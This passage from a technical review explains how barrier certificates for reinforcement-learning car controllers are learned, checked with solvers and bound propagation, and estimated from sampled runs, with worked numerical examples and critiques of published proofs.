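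*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) reports that the loop adds computation and scales poorly as the networks or the number of state variables grow. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) uses guarantees that hold with a stated confidence level rather than with certainty. It improves the controller using the gap between two barrier regions, one for a lower bound on the violation rate and one for an upper bound.

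### Learning without a single violation

Luo and Ma (2022), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, aim to avoid safety violations during training as well as afterwards. They start without a model of how the system moves, but with a controller that is safe and earns almost no reward. Their algorithm, CRABS, repeats four steps.

1. Collect data with a randomly varied version of the current controller. Before each action, check a batch of random options against the barrier and take one that should keep h at zero or more. If none passes, use the current controller's own action.
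2. Train several networks to predict the next state from this data. Their separate predictions stand in for the range of states that could come next.
3. Train a barrier for the current controller, using the worst of those predictions.
4. Improve the controller's reward while training it to keep satisfying the barrier.

The barrier has the form

h(s) = 1 − softplus(f(s) − f(s₀)) − U(s)

where f is a neural network, s₀ is the starting state and softplus(x) = log(1 + eˣ), which is always positive. U is a handwritten function that is close to 0 at typical safe states and above 1 at unsafe ones. At the start, softplus(0) is about 0.69, so h is about 0.31. At any unsafe state h is negative, whatever f has learned. Two of the three conditions therefore hold by design, and training has to deal only with the condition on the next state.

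For that condition, the algorithm searches the region h ≥ 0 for the state with the lowest worst-case prediction for the next value of h, and adjusts f to raise that value. It keeps a group of candidate states and moves them by random steps that favour worse violations. An extra loss term penalises shrinking the region certified in the previous round, because a very small region would leave the controller too little room to explore.

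Luo and Ma tested CRABS on two tasks with a pendulum and two with a pole on a moving cart. Three of the tasks reward behaviour close to the safety limit. In one, the reward is highest when the pendulum leans at the largest angle at which the motor can still hold it, about 24 degrees, and a small overshoot can make recovery impossible. In another, the reward grows with the cart's distance from the centre, but the pole must stay within about 11 degrees of vertical.

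CRABS ran four times on each task without a violation. All four comparison algorithms had many violations, with at least 80 unsafe runs even on a simple pendulum task. One of them, soft actor-critic, earned more reward than CRABS on both cart tasks. When Luo and Ma replaced the learned barrier with a handwritten one, their algorithm earned little reward and had many violations, so learning the barrier improved both reward and safety.

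The action check protected the system while it explored, but CRABS also trains the controller itself to satisfy the barrier. It therefore has a stronger claim to producing a safe learned controller than a method that only trains a network behind a filter. Luo and Ma still say they have no end-to-end formal guarantee. Their search can miss a violating state, and they call their way of estimating the range of next states heuristic. The tasks have only two to four state variables, and Luo and Ma found it harder to learn an accurate model when there were more. A car at a busy junction would need more, because it has to track several numbers for each nearby vehicle.

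### Why zero loss and zero crashes are not proofs

Zero loss on sampled states leaves the states in between unchecked, and denser sampling soon becomes impractical. The example car has three state variables, so a grid with 100 values of each has a million states. If the gap ranges up to 200 metres, neighbouring gap values are still about 2 metres apart. With ten state variables, the same grid would need 10²⁰ points.

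Some methods design the loss so that a value of zero proves the barrier certificate is valid. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) computes the loss over whole sets of states, using bounds on the network's values across each set. If the total loss is zero, the network is a valid certificate for the model. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) restricts both the barrier and the controller to monotone networks, whose outputs move in only one direction as an input rises. The values of such a network at two opposite corners of a box bound its values everywhere inside, and a loss of zero certifies safety. A safety case that cites zero loss should therefore state which loss the developer used.

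Crash-free drives in simulation also leave unvisited states unchecked. Kim notes that a system can succeed in a million trials and fail in the next, and that demonstrations often use only 10 to 100 trials.

The choice of simulated vehicle matters too. Kim criticises safety demonstrations on robots that can stop instantly, because such a robot can avoid any fixed obstacle by standing still and doesn't need a barrier. A car at speed v with braking deceleration b needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, which is 56 metres at 30 m/s with braking of 8 m/s². If h is the distance to a stationary obstacle, it is still positive at 20 metres, although the car can no longer avoid a crash by braking. Thousands of crash-free drives could fail to reveal this error if none of them included such a state.

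## Checking a trained barrier with automated solvers

Automated solvers check a candidate barrier by searching the whole region for a counterexample. They work on formulas and blocks of states, so a completed search covers infinitely many states.

### Searching for a violation

The developer writes down the opposite of the desired result and asks whether any state satisfies it. For the example car, the question is whether the region contains a state with

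h ≥ 0 and ψ < 0

where ψ = ḣ + k·h, as before. The query also has to include the equations of motion and every weight in the controller's network, because ḣ depends on the network's command.

Many researchers pass such queries to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that checks whether any values of the variables meet a set of logical and arithmetic constraints. If the answer is "satisfiable", the solver also returns a violating state, while "unsatisfiable" means that no such state exists. If the solver runs out of time, the result is inconclusive.

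An "unsatisfiable" result amounts to a mathematical proof, but only about the query as written. If the equations of motion are wrong, the proof does not apply to the real car. A query can also contradict itself. If one line limits v to 30 metres per second and another, written with km/h in mind, requires v to be at least 50, no state satisfies both, and the solver reports no counterexample however bad the barrier is. An assessor can catch this by removing the violation condition from the query and checking that some state meets the remaining constraints.

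A bug in the solver could also produce a false proof. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery system, points to tools that reduce this risk. One of them, SMTCoq, uses a formally verified checker to recheck a solver's result inside the proof assistant Coq, so the assessor does not have to trust the solver.

### Bounding a block of states

Solvers can handle a block of states at once by calculating a lower limit for ψ across the block. Let r be the leader's speed minus the car's, and let the controller be a simple formula instead of a network:

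a = 0.2·h + 0.5·r

When t is 2 seconds and k is 0.5 per second, ψ is r − 2a + 0.5·h, which simplifies to 0.1·h, so the condition holds wherever h is zero or more.

A program that bounds each term separately misses the simplification. In the block where h runs from 10 to 20 metres and r from −5 to 0 metres per second, the acceleration a can be as high as 4, so the program calculates that ψ is at least −5 − 8 + 5 = −8. The true minimum is 1. A lower bound of −8 doesn't prove the condition, so the program splits the block and tries again. With h between 10 and 11 and r between −0.5 and 0, the lower bound is 0.1, which is enough. One hundred blocks of that size cover the original block, and the same calculation proves the condition in all of them.

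Linear bound propagation reduces the splitting. The program carries a formula in h and r through the calculation instead of a lowest and highest number for each term. In this example, the r terms cancel, and the program gets the correct minimum of 1 on the first attempt.

A neural network is harder because its neurons aren't linear. A common type, the ReLU, outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. If the input can be anywhere from −1 to 3, the program encloses the bent graph between two straight lines, for example zero below and 0.75·(input + 1) above. At an input of zero, the upper line gives 0.75, although the neuron outputs zero. These errors build up from layer to layer. Smaller blocks reduce them, and if a neuron's input stays on one side of zero throughout a block, the lines match its output exactly.

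*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how to apply a leading program of this kind to controllers. Alpha-beta-CROWN can process tens of thousands of blocks at once on a graphics processor. It returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown", and "unknown" often means only that the bounds were still too loose when time ran out.

The amount of computation grows with the network because more layers mean looser bounds and therefore more splitting. Exact solvers avoid loose bounds by treating each ReLU as either on or off, but 40 undecided neurons have about a trillion on-off combinations. Good solvers rule out most of these early. Still, the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known method is fast in every case.

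The number of state variables matters even more. Halving a block along every axis produces 8 smaller blocks when there are three variables and 1,024 when there are ten.

### What a small tolerance does

In the example, ψ is exactly zero where h is zero. A program that bounds each term separately will calculate a slightly negative lower bound for any block touching that edge, no matter how small, so it would keep splitting blocks forever. Developers therefore add a small number to one side of the inequality, and the choice of side matters.

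In *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems*, Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues (2018) require their barrier to fall at a rate of more than 10⁻⁶. This is stricter than the theorem needs, since it requires only that the barrier fall. Li, Zhong and colleagues instead accept a violation of up to 10⁻⁶ in a code example for a related function, which proves that a system settles at a fixed point.

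In a system without randomness, a tolerance of the second kind is often harmless. If the solver has proved only that ḣ ≥ −k·h − ε, the earlier proof still works for h + ε/k, so h never falls below −ε/k. With ε at 10⁻⁶ and k at 0.5, the car could break its distance rule by at most 0.002 millimetres. The solver must also check the condition in the thin strip outside the safe set where −ε/k ≤ h < 0.

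The same tolerance can make a probability bound useless because it acts like a drift allowance at each step. An allowance of 10⁻⁶ per step is far too large for a safety case that needs 10⁻⁷ per hour.

The car's arithmetic is another source of small errors. Tuncali and colleagues note that their simulation software and their solver, dReal, may evaluate exponentials and network weights slightly differently, so they assume that the deployed controller computes exactly what the solver checked. Someone would have to test that assumption on the car's own processor.

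### A complete proof for a simple car

Tuncali and colleagues studied a car that moves at constant speed and can only steer. Its state consists of its distance from a straight path and the angle between its heading and the path. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning steers the car, with one hidden layer of 10 to 1,000 neurons. The car starts within 1 unit of the path, with its heading within about 11 degrees of the path's direction. It must never stray more than 5 units from the path or turn almost at right angles to it.

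1. A linear program fits a quadratic function W to simulated drives so that W falls along each of them.
2. dReal searches the region between the starting states and the unsafe states for a point where W doesn't fall.
3. If it finds one, a simulation from that point supplies new data, and the fit starts again.
4. Once dReal finds no such point, the program picks a level ℓ, and dReal checks that the area where W ≤ ℓ contains every starting state and no unsafe one.

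The barrier is then W − ℓ, and its boundary is an ellipse around the starting states. dReal proved the conditions over the whole region for controllers of every size tested. The complete procedure took an average of 32 seconds with 20 neurons, 746 seconds with 300 and 153 seconds with 1,000, so size alone evidently didn't determine the difficulty.

This was already a full proof for a controller trained by reinforcement learning in 2018. But it covered a car following a straight path at constant speed with no traffic, which leaves out most of what makes driving dangerous. The researchers also cautioned that they hadn't yet tried the method on a real design.

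### When only part of the boundary passes

For more realistic vehicles, Qin, Weng and Gao (2022) proved the condition on only most of the boundary in *Quantifying Safety of Learning-based Self-Driving Control Using Almost-Barrier Functions*. An almost-barrier function may violate the condition on a limited share of the boundary, which is the surface where the function equals zero. Their controller had two layers of 128 neurons and followed a track without obstacles or other cars. The barrier was a network with one layer of 256 neurons.

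One way to check a trained barrier is to divide the space around its boundary into small cells, use bounds on the barrier network to test whether the car moves inwards in each cell, and retrain the barrier on the failures.

| Simulated car | Speed | State variables the barrier uses | Cells in the grid | Retraining rounds | Boundary certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tyre slip | 30 m/s | 3 of 3 | 742,500 | 50 | 99.05% |
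| Tyre slip | 10 m/s | 2 of 5 | 22,500 | 440 | 86.4% |
| TORCS racing simulator | 20 m/s | 2 | 22,500 | 587 | 91.14% |

Each training round took 45 to 62 seconds, so the full training took roughly 50 minutes for the simplest car and over seven hours for the racing simulator.

In an uncertified cell, the check failed to show that the car moves inwards. The car may leave the set there, or the bounds may be too loose to show that it doesn't. Either way, the set is not proven forward invariant, because a car that starts in the middle could drive to an uncertified stretch and cross it. Certifying 99.05% of the boundary also doesn't mean that the car has a 99.05% probability of staying safe, because the remaining 0.95% could be the part it approaches most often, such as the outside of a tight bend.

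Qin and colleagues use the uncertified cells to build a warning system. They work backwards from these cells to find the states from which the car could reach one within 50 time steps on the sharpest curve allowed. A monitor can then alert a human driver in time to take over. In a car without a driver, an automatic fallback would have to take over, and the safety case would need separate evidence for that fallback.

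Even the certified cells depend on estimates. The researchers treated the simulator as a black box and inferred from samples how the motion varies within a cell, assuming that higher-order effects are negligible. In the two tests with tyre slip, the barrier uses only the distance and angle errors. To calculate the motion, they filled in the missing quantities, such as sideways speed, from the nearest recorded state. Certifying a cell therefore gives little assurance about a car that arrives at the same position and angle but is sliding faster. This makes the 91.14% for the racing simulator considerably weaker evidence than the 99.05% for the simplest car.

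The safe set is also unusual because it began as the states the trained car visited, and a vote among neighbouring samples labelled each later counterexample safe or unsafe. An assessor would have to check separately that the final boundary lies on the road.

### Small networks and larger regions

Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) required complete proofs in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*. Their system is a simulated spacecraft docking with another. It has four state variables, two for position and two for velocity. A Lyapunov barrier certificate proves that a system avoids unsafe states and reaches its goal. Here, it had to prove that the spacecraft obeys a speed limit that tightens near the target and that it eventually docks.

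The controller had two layers of 20 neurons and the certificate two layers of 30. The researchers trained the two together and used Marabou, a solver built for neural networks, to search for counterexamples. Each run had a 12-hour limit.

With a single certificate, all five runs succeeded when the spacecraft started within 2 metres of the target along each axis, and they took 1.9 hours on average. At 3 metres two of the five succeeded, and at 4 metres none did. The researchers then linked several certificates, so that each new controller only has to bring the spacecraft to the region the previous certificate already covers. Linking five certificates extended the starting region to 11 metres and took 7.7 hours on average, or 5.7 hours in the fastest run.

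The researchers chose roughly the smallest networks for which the loop would finish in reasonable time. In an earlier test without proofs, a controller with two layers of 64 neurons docked and obeyed the speed limit in all 4,000 simulated runs. A controller with layers of 16 neurons obeyed the limit in only 30% of runs, and one with layers of 32 neurons in only 5%. Retraining on counterexamples produced a provably safe network of a size that had done badly with ordinary training. Still, a developer may have to give up the network that performs best in tests to get one that a solver can check.

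The proof also has thin margins. The certificate's value need only fall by 10⁻⁷ per step, which is barely more than a rounding error in 32-bit arithmetic for values near 1.

### Adding sensor noise

Zhi and colleagues first look for a certificate of complete safety. If they can't find one, they look for bounds on the probability of safety. They tested this method on four standard control problems with two to four state variables, including the pole on a moving cart.

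Their program uses interval bounds to check the conditions on the barrier's own values. For the condition on its expected next value, it checks a grid of states and requires a margin large enough to cover the gaps between them:

ζ = τ·L_B·(1 + L_f·(1 + L_π))

Here τ is the grid spacing, and L_B, L_f and L_π limit how steeply the barrier, the dynamics and the controller can change. If τ is 0.01, L_B is 2, L_f is 1 and L_π is 5, then ζ is 0.14. At every grid state, the barrier's expected next value must then be at least 0.14 below its current value, which is hard to achieve when the barrier's important values lie between 0 and 1. A spacing of 0.0001 would reduce the margin to 0.0014, but with four state variables the grid would need 100 million times as many points.

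Finding a barrier for the probability bounds took 280 to 2,892 seconds on average, depending on the problem and the bound. Looser conditions that span two steps saved about a quarter of the time but gave weaker bounds. At the highest noise level, the search for complete safety failed on the other three problems, as it had on the pole. Simulations of those three produced between 43 and 1,113 failures.

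The probability bounds enclosed the simulated safety rates. Adding those rates to the training loss improved the lower bounds by 47.5% on average. The proof remains valid because the program checks the finished barrier without relying on the simulations. Unlike an almost-barrier, a barrier that passes meets its conditions everywhere they are required to hold, and if it is weak, its probability bound is loose.

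### How far the methods have scaled

*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) extends linear bounds to the gradient of a barrier network, which determines how fast the barrier changes as the car moves. The program divides the region into triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, and splits any for which the bounds are inconclusive. Most splits occur where the barrier or its condition is close to zero.

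The method certified the whole region in all six test cases. One barrier with two layers of 64 neurons took 1.66 seconds, compared with 635 seconds for dReal. A barrier with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons took 145 seconds, while dReal timed out. The tests ran on a consumer graphics card with 6 GB of memory, so larger networks are probably feasible. The hardest case, which appears to be the cart-pole system with four state variables, took 36 minutes and used 3.03 million regions, although its network was one of the smaller ones.

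*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (November 2026) covers by far the largest systems. Its method certified a motorway model with 1,000 state variables in 542 seconds and a network of 13,659 oscillators in 787 seconds. Two comparison methods handled a system with two variables but did not finish within 12 hours on the same system with three variables.

The method is fast because it assumes that the system itself is monotone, meaning that raising any state variable never lowers any variable at the next step. In the motorway model, the variables are traffic densities on stretches of road, and a denser stretch doesn't lead to lower density anywhere. Car following isn't monotone, because a larger gap lets the following car speed up, and a higher speed shrinks the gap. Any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but the result for 1,000 road segments isn't evidence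 that the method would work for a car among ten others. The proofs with three or four state variables are the better guide to that problem.

### A published certificate with a counterexample

A solver is of little help if the query leaves out the controller. Barhoumi, Zaki and Tahar (2026), in *Formal Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Vehicles using Barrier Certificates*, wrote a barrier for car following by hand. It uses time to collision, the gap s divided by the closing speed u:

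B = s/u − T

where T is the shortest acceptable time, such as 3 seconds. Their printed condition says that whenever B is zero or more, B must not fall. The query asks the solver Z3 for a state with B ≥ 0 and a negative rate of change. It requires the following car to be the faster one and limits accelerations to between −6 and 3 metres per second squared.

A counterexample is easy to find by hand. Suppose the gap is 100 metres and closing at a steady 10 metres per second. Time to collision is 10 seconds, so B is 7. A second later the gap is 90 metres and time to collision is 9 seconds. B is falling by one second every second even though neither car is accelerating, which the query permits. Z3 should therefore return "satisfiable", and the printed algorithm should report the system as unsafe.

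The missing ingredient is braking. Let b be the relative braking, the rate at which the closing speed falls. Time to collision then changes at the rate

−1 + s·b/u²

so it stops falling only if b is at least u²/s. For the counterexample that is 1 metre per second squared. Nothing in the printed query makes either car accelerate or brake by any particular amount. Barhoumi and colleagues describe the barrier as formally verified. Perhaps Z3 received constraints that the algorithm doesn't show, but a safety case could not rely on a proof with unstated premises.

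A car 100 metres back is in no immediate danger, and relaxing the condition to let B fall at a rate of up to k·B would remove this counterexample. With k at 0.2 per second, B may fall by 1.4 a second. But the relaxation doesn't help at the edge of the safe set, where B is zero. If T is 3 seconds, a car with a gap of 30 metres and a closing speed of 10 metres per second is at that edge, and it needs relative braking of 3.3 metres per second squared whatever the value of k. The query still allows the car not to brake, so the condition fails there.

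Repairing the certificate would require a controller that brakes and a limit on how hard the lead car can brake. If both cars brake at 6 m/s², the closing speed stays constant and the time to collision keeps falling. Even if the lead car holds a steady speed, braking at 6 m/s² when B is zero keeps it from going negative only for closing speeds up to 18 m/s. A car approaching stationary traffic at 30 m/s with a gap of 90 m would need to brake at 10 m/s² to keep B from going negative, although braking at 5 m/s² is enough to stop in time.

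Time to collision also misses the risk of following too closely. A car 5 metres behind another at the same speed has an infinite time to collision, which counts as perfectly safe. If the leader then brakes at 6 m/s² and the follower takes a second to react, the gap has shrunk to 2 metres by the time the follower responds, and the time to collision has dropped to a third of a second.

Barhoumi and colleagues obtained the paper's main result, up to 40% fewer conflicts, by taking recordings of vehicles on German motorways, lowering the speed of those whose time to collision was too short, and recalculating the time to collision. For example, a vehicle 20 metres from its leader and closing at 10 metres per second has 2 seconds to collision. Lowering its speed by 4 metres per second raises this to 3.3 seconds, which is above the 3-second threshold for a conflict. The solver played no part in this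 calculation, so the result would be the same if Z3 had found a counterexample. No controller had to brake a car either, and the recorded drivers behind could not react to the slower vehicle.

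## Estimating safety from sampled trajectories

A solver needs the equations of motion, and nobody has them in full for a car in traffic because the other drivers are part of the system. A developer who can run the car, or a simulator of it, can instead record many trajectories (a trajectory is the sequence of states in one run) and draw a statistical conclusion from them. This works even if the developer can't inspect the simulator's code or the controller's weights.

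### The two numbers in the guarantee

A guarantee from samples means that, with confidence 1 − β, a new run fails with probability at most ε, where β and ε are both small. The violation probability ε is the highest failure rate the developer claims for future runs, and β limits the chance that an unlucky sample led the developer to a false claim.

Suppose the developer records N independent runs and none fails. If the true failure rate were above ε, the chance of this happening would be below (1 − ε)^N, which is at most e^(−εN). Setting e^(−εN) equal to β gives the simplest sample-size rule:

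N ≈ ln(1/β)/ε

With β at 10⁻⁶, showing that ε is 10⁻³ takes about 13,800 runs without a failure, and showing 10⁻⁸ takes about 1.4 billion. Lowering β from 0.05 to 10⁻⁶ multiplies the number of runs, N, by only 4.6, while each tenfold reduction in ε multiplies it by ten.

This guarantee limits the failure rate averaged over starting states, whereas a proved bound holds from every starting state and has no β. If a million developers each tested a controller with a failure rate just above 0.001 on 13,800 runs, about one of them would see no failures and wrongly claim a rate of at most 0.001. β is the chance that such a controller passes the test, not the chance that a car that passed is unsafe.

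### Fitting a barrier to recorded runs

Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis*, train a neural network B as a barrier without knowing the dynamics. Prajna and Jadbabaie's first two conditions, B ≤ 0 at starting states and B > 0 at unsafe ones, involve only the network, so a developer can check them without a model of the car. The third condition concerns motion, and the method tests it only along the recorded runs. In a run of T steps, B may rise at each step by less than

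(lowest B at an unsafe state − highest B at a starting state)/T.

If B is at most −0.5 at the starting states and rises by less than 0.01 per step, it stays below 0.5 throughout a 100-step run. The run therefore can't reach an unsafe state, where B is at least 0.5.

Since training fits the network to these runs, its success on them proves little by itself. Rickard and colleagues correct for this with compression, the number of recorded runs needed to produce the same network. If 20 runs out of 10,000 determine the network, the other 9,980 act much like fresh tests. A smaller compression gives a smaller ε, but the developer learns the compression only after training. The bound scales well with the number of state variables, whereas the guarantees of an earlier method, which samples individual states, worsen exponentially with that number.

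A run that meets all the barrier conditions is safe, but a safe run may violate some of them. Counting unsafe runs therefore bounds the failure rate at least as tightly as checking the barrier conditions on the same fresh test runs. The barrier's advantage is that it assigns a value to every state, which a filter or monitor could use during the drive.

Recording thousands of independent runs on a real vehicle may be too expensive. *Data-Driven Stochastic Control* (2025) builds a stochastic control barrier from a single recorded trajectory, though according to the paper, methods using many independent runs apply to a general class of nonlinear systems.

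### Scenario optimisation

Scenario optimisation replaces a requirement on a probability with a requirement on each of N sampled runs. *PAS* (Singh and Easwaran, 2024) applies it to controllers already trained by reinforcement learning. The simulator assigns a penalty to every step the system spends in an unsafe region, and gives later penalties less weight. A run is a violation if its weighted total exceeds a threshold α.

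1. Run the controller N times in the simulator.
2. Count the k runs that are violations and set them aside.
3. Fit a barrier to the remaining runs, adjusting it so that states inside its region lead to other states inside it. The barrier is a weighted sum of the state variables plus a constant.
4. Calculate ε from N, k and β.

For a barrier with at most five parameters, they use

ε = (k + L + √(L² + 2kL))/N

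where L is ln(1/β). With 10,000 runs and β at 10⁻⁵, ε is 0.0023 if there are no violations and 0.016 if there are 100. A developer who sees 1% of runs fail can therefore claim a failure rate of at most 1.6%.

On each of three simple tasks, Singh and Easwaran tested two controllers, one trained longer than the other. The table gives the lower bounds on the probability of a safe run, using 10,000 runs, a confidence of 0.99999 and α = 20.

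| Task | Longer training | Shorter training |
|---|---|---|
| Steering around an unsafe region | 0.997 | 0.333 |
| Driving an underpowered car up a hill | 0.824 | 0.303 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 0.984 | 0.141 |

A run can count as safe here even if it includes unsafe steps. In the first two tasks, each unsafe step carries a penalty of 10, so a run can include two without exceeding the threshold, and more if they come late. With a discount of 1% per step, an unsafe state at step 100 would add only 3.7. Even for the better steering controller, the fitted barrier region contained 2,431 recorded unsafe states. In a safety case for a car, a single collision would have to count as a violation, whenever it happened.

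The barrier also doesn't affect the figures in the table. The formula uses only the number of runs, the number of violations and β, so a badly fitted barrier would get the same ε as a good one. The 0.997 therefore describes the controller's runs. It doesn't certify that a car inside the fitted region will stay there, because that property is a goal of step 3 but isn't guaranteed.

The formula requires a count of all violations. With a stricter threshold of 15, about 8,000 of the poorer steering controller's 10,000 runs were violations, and the bound on the probability of a safe run was around 0.2. Entering only 100 violations as k would raise the bound to 0.984. Singh and Easwaran tried such understated counts and warn that the resulting probabilities are incorrect. An assessor would need the log of every run, including those the developer set aside.

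### Upper and lower barriers

*Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) bounds the failure rate from both sides and uses the gap between the two bounds to choose further training. The controller takes images as input. A variational autoencoder, a type of neural network, compresses each image into a short list of numbers and can turn such a list back into an image. These lists are the states on which two barriers are defined. One barrier encloses a cautious region that grows outwards from the starting states, and the other encloses a generous region that shrinks inwards.

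The states between the two barriers are "tentatively unsafe". The program looks for starting states from which earlier runs reached or came near these states, and continues training from those starting states. It then samples trajectories from the new controller and calculates both bounds again.

The full version, *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, gives results for a simulated four-legged robot called Ant and for the pole on a cart. Each pair of bounds comes from 1,000 runs, with β set to 0.001.

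| Second phase of training | Failure rate, Ant | Failure rate, pole on cart |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.11 to 0.41 | 0.21 to 0.48 |
| Scenario generation | 0.09 to 0.18 | 0.10 to 0.15 |
| More ordinary training | 0.20 to 0.45 | 0.21 to 0.43 |
| Curriculum adversarial training | 0.09 to 0.24 | 0.10 to 0.19 |

Scenario generation narrowed the bounds far more than the same amount of ordinary training. Curriculum adversarial training, which disturbs the controller as it learns, narrowed them almost as much. On the pole task, the new upper bound is below the old lower bound, so the controller must have improved if both bounds are right. On Ant, the two ranges overlap, so the change could reflect a more precise estimate of a similar failure rate. A controller that may fail in 15% of runs is far too unreliable for a car.

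Sampling error explains little of the first range's width. At this confidence level, counting failures in 1,000 runs would estimate the failure rate to within about five percentage points. Prashant and Easwaran attribute loose bounds to several causes, including disturbances and limited exploration.

Their shortcut formula for ε is also too optimistic. For a barrier with two parameters and no violations in 1,000 runs, it gives 0.0047, while the theorem behind it requires 0.0092. Even the simple rule, which does not account for fitting a barrier, gives 0.0069. The discrepancy is proportionally smaller when there are many violations, but it grows with the number of parameters. An assessor should recalculate ε from the theorem.

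### Simulated runs and road miles

Kalra and Paddock applied the simple rule to road testing in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Showing with 95% confidence that automated cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would take 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

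Waymo, an American robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is almost the RAND figure, but the company says it still has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths. Road evidence is much stronger for more frequent events. Crashes with a serious injury or worse were 95% below the human benchmark, or about 3 crashes compared with the 58 expected of human drivers.

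Simulation removes the need to drive the required miles on real roads. If simulating one mile takes one second on one processor, 1,000 processors can simulate 1.4 billion miles in 16 days. The accuracy of the safety estimate then depends on how closely the simulated miles resemble real ones.

Counting evidence from before the road test can also reduce the mileage needed. Strigini's *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs* presents a method that derives the least favourable conclusion consistent with a minimal statement of prior confidence. In one example, a developer who is already 90% confident that the car meets a stricter target needs only a quarter of the mileage RAND calculated, while one who is 10% confident needs more than RAND's figure. Strigini suggests that prior confidence could come from simple safety guards with strong assurance, and a solver-checked barrier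 might qualify.

The method can also support a more modest claim, about whether the next period of driving will be accident-free. With 90% prior confidence in a much lower accident rate, one accident-free vehicle-year gives at least a 94.5% probability that the next five will be accident-free. If they are, the operator has six accident-free vehicle-years and can repeat the argument for the next 30.

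### Independence, retraining and simulator errors

All these calculations assume independent runs. Suppose a developer cuts 13,800 clips from 50 long drives, and the car's faults affect either every clip from a drive or none. The sample then contains only 50 independent observations. If no clip shows a fault, the sample supports an ε of 0.24 instead of 0.001, with β at 10⁻⁶.

The runs must also come from the traffic the car will meet. Suppose the car crashes whenever a lorry ahead sheds its load, which happens in one drive in 100,000. There is an 87% chance that none of the 13,800 runs includes one of these events. The claim that ε is at most 0.001 is still true, because the actual failure rate is 0.00001. But if the car moves to a quarry road where lorries shed loads in one drive in 100, it will fail ten times as often as the claim allows. The assumption that runs sampled during training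 represent those in deployment is one of the hardest to justify for a car on public roads, though *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* calls it a "trivial assumption".

A retrained controller steers into different states, so the old runs no longer sample its behaviour. Prashant and Easwaran therefore recalculated their bounds after the second phase of training. Road mileage has the same problem. Waymo's total, for example, combines many software releases. Strigini argues that a car should get some credit for past driving after an upgrade meant to make it safer, but that the amount depends on how confident the developer can be that the upgrade was an improvement. The ideal case for such calculations is "invariance of everything", according to a contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a safety engineers'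 mailing list.

Choosing a barrier after seeing the test data weakens the guarantee too. A developer who tries 1,000 barriers on the same runs and reports one that passes has had 1,000 chances to be misled. If the list of barriers was fixed in advance, dividing β by 1,000 corrects for this and raises the required number of runs from 13,800 to only 20,700. Training a network searches through far more functions than that and uses the data to choose among them. If the developer instead freezes the controller and the barrier before drawing fresh runs, the simple rule applies to networks of any size. If a fresh run fails and the developer retrains on it, the next test needs new runs.

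More runs do not correct errors in the simulator. The lead vehicles that Squires and colleagues simulated never make an emergency stop, so even a billion runs would not include one. Even if a developer could show that no event's probability differs by more than 0.001 between simulated and real drives, the failure rate on the road could be bounded only by ε + 0.001. That bound would be 0.002 with 13,800 failure-free runs and 0.00100001 with 1.4 billion.

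## How the barrier's parameters trade safety against accuracy and performance

The developer chooses several numbers that the proofs don't fix. For the example car, these are the required time gap t, the response parameter k and any extra margin for error. A learned barrier also needs a threshold between the states it labels safe and those it labels unsafe. The same theorem can hold across a wide range of these values while the car drives very differently at each end of the range.

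### The required time gap

The barrier h = s − t·v can use any positive t, provided the brakes can meet the condition. Gunter and colleagues chose 2 seconds to match the common two-second rule. At 30 metres per second, the required gap is 30 metres when t is 1 second, 60 metres at 2 seconds and 90 metres at 3 seconds. If 5-metre cars kept exactly these gaps, one lane would carry about 3,100, 1,700 and 1,100 cars an hour, respectively.

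With a short time gap t, a state inside the safe set is more likely to end in a crash. Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second, and the leader can brake at 8 metres per second squared but the follower at only 5. If both brake fully, the leader stops in 56 metres and the follower in 90, so the follower needs a gap of 34 metres even if it reacts instantly. When t is 1 second, a gap of 30 metres counts as safe, which is too short to avoid a crash. When t is 2 seconds, the minimum gap is 60 metres, which gives the follower almost 0.9 seconds to react.

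A long time gap t makes needless braking more likely. For example, a car is travelling at 30 metres per second, 70 metres behind a leader travelling at 25. If t is 2 seconds and k is 0.5 per second, h is 10 metres and the car may hold its speed. If t is 2.5 seconds and k is unchanged, h is −5 metres and the car must brake at 3 metres per second squared.

A longer time gap t reduces the braking needed at the edge of the safe set, which is (v − w)/t, where v is the car's speed and w is the leader's. If the brakes can deliver 8 metres per second squared, the car can brake hard enough at the edge for a leader up to 8 metres per second slower when t is 1 second, and up to 16 metres per second slower when t is 2 seconds.

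The developer could also choose a different rule. *On the Safety of Connected Cruise Control* (Molnar, Orosz and Ames, 2023) compares barriers based on time gap, time to conflict and distance alone. Time to conflict is the time to collision after subtracting a fixed safe distance from the gap. For the car at 30 metres per second behind a leader at 25, a 2-second time gap requires 60 metres, while a 2-second time to conflict requires 10 metres plus the fixed distance. If neither car reverses and both time-based rules use the same time, a car that keeps the time gap also meets the other two rules.

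The time-to-conflict rule allows shorter gaps, but its barrier contains the leader's speed, so the filter has to know the leader's acceleration. This is hard to get from radar, and Molnar and colleagues assume that the leader sends it by radio.

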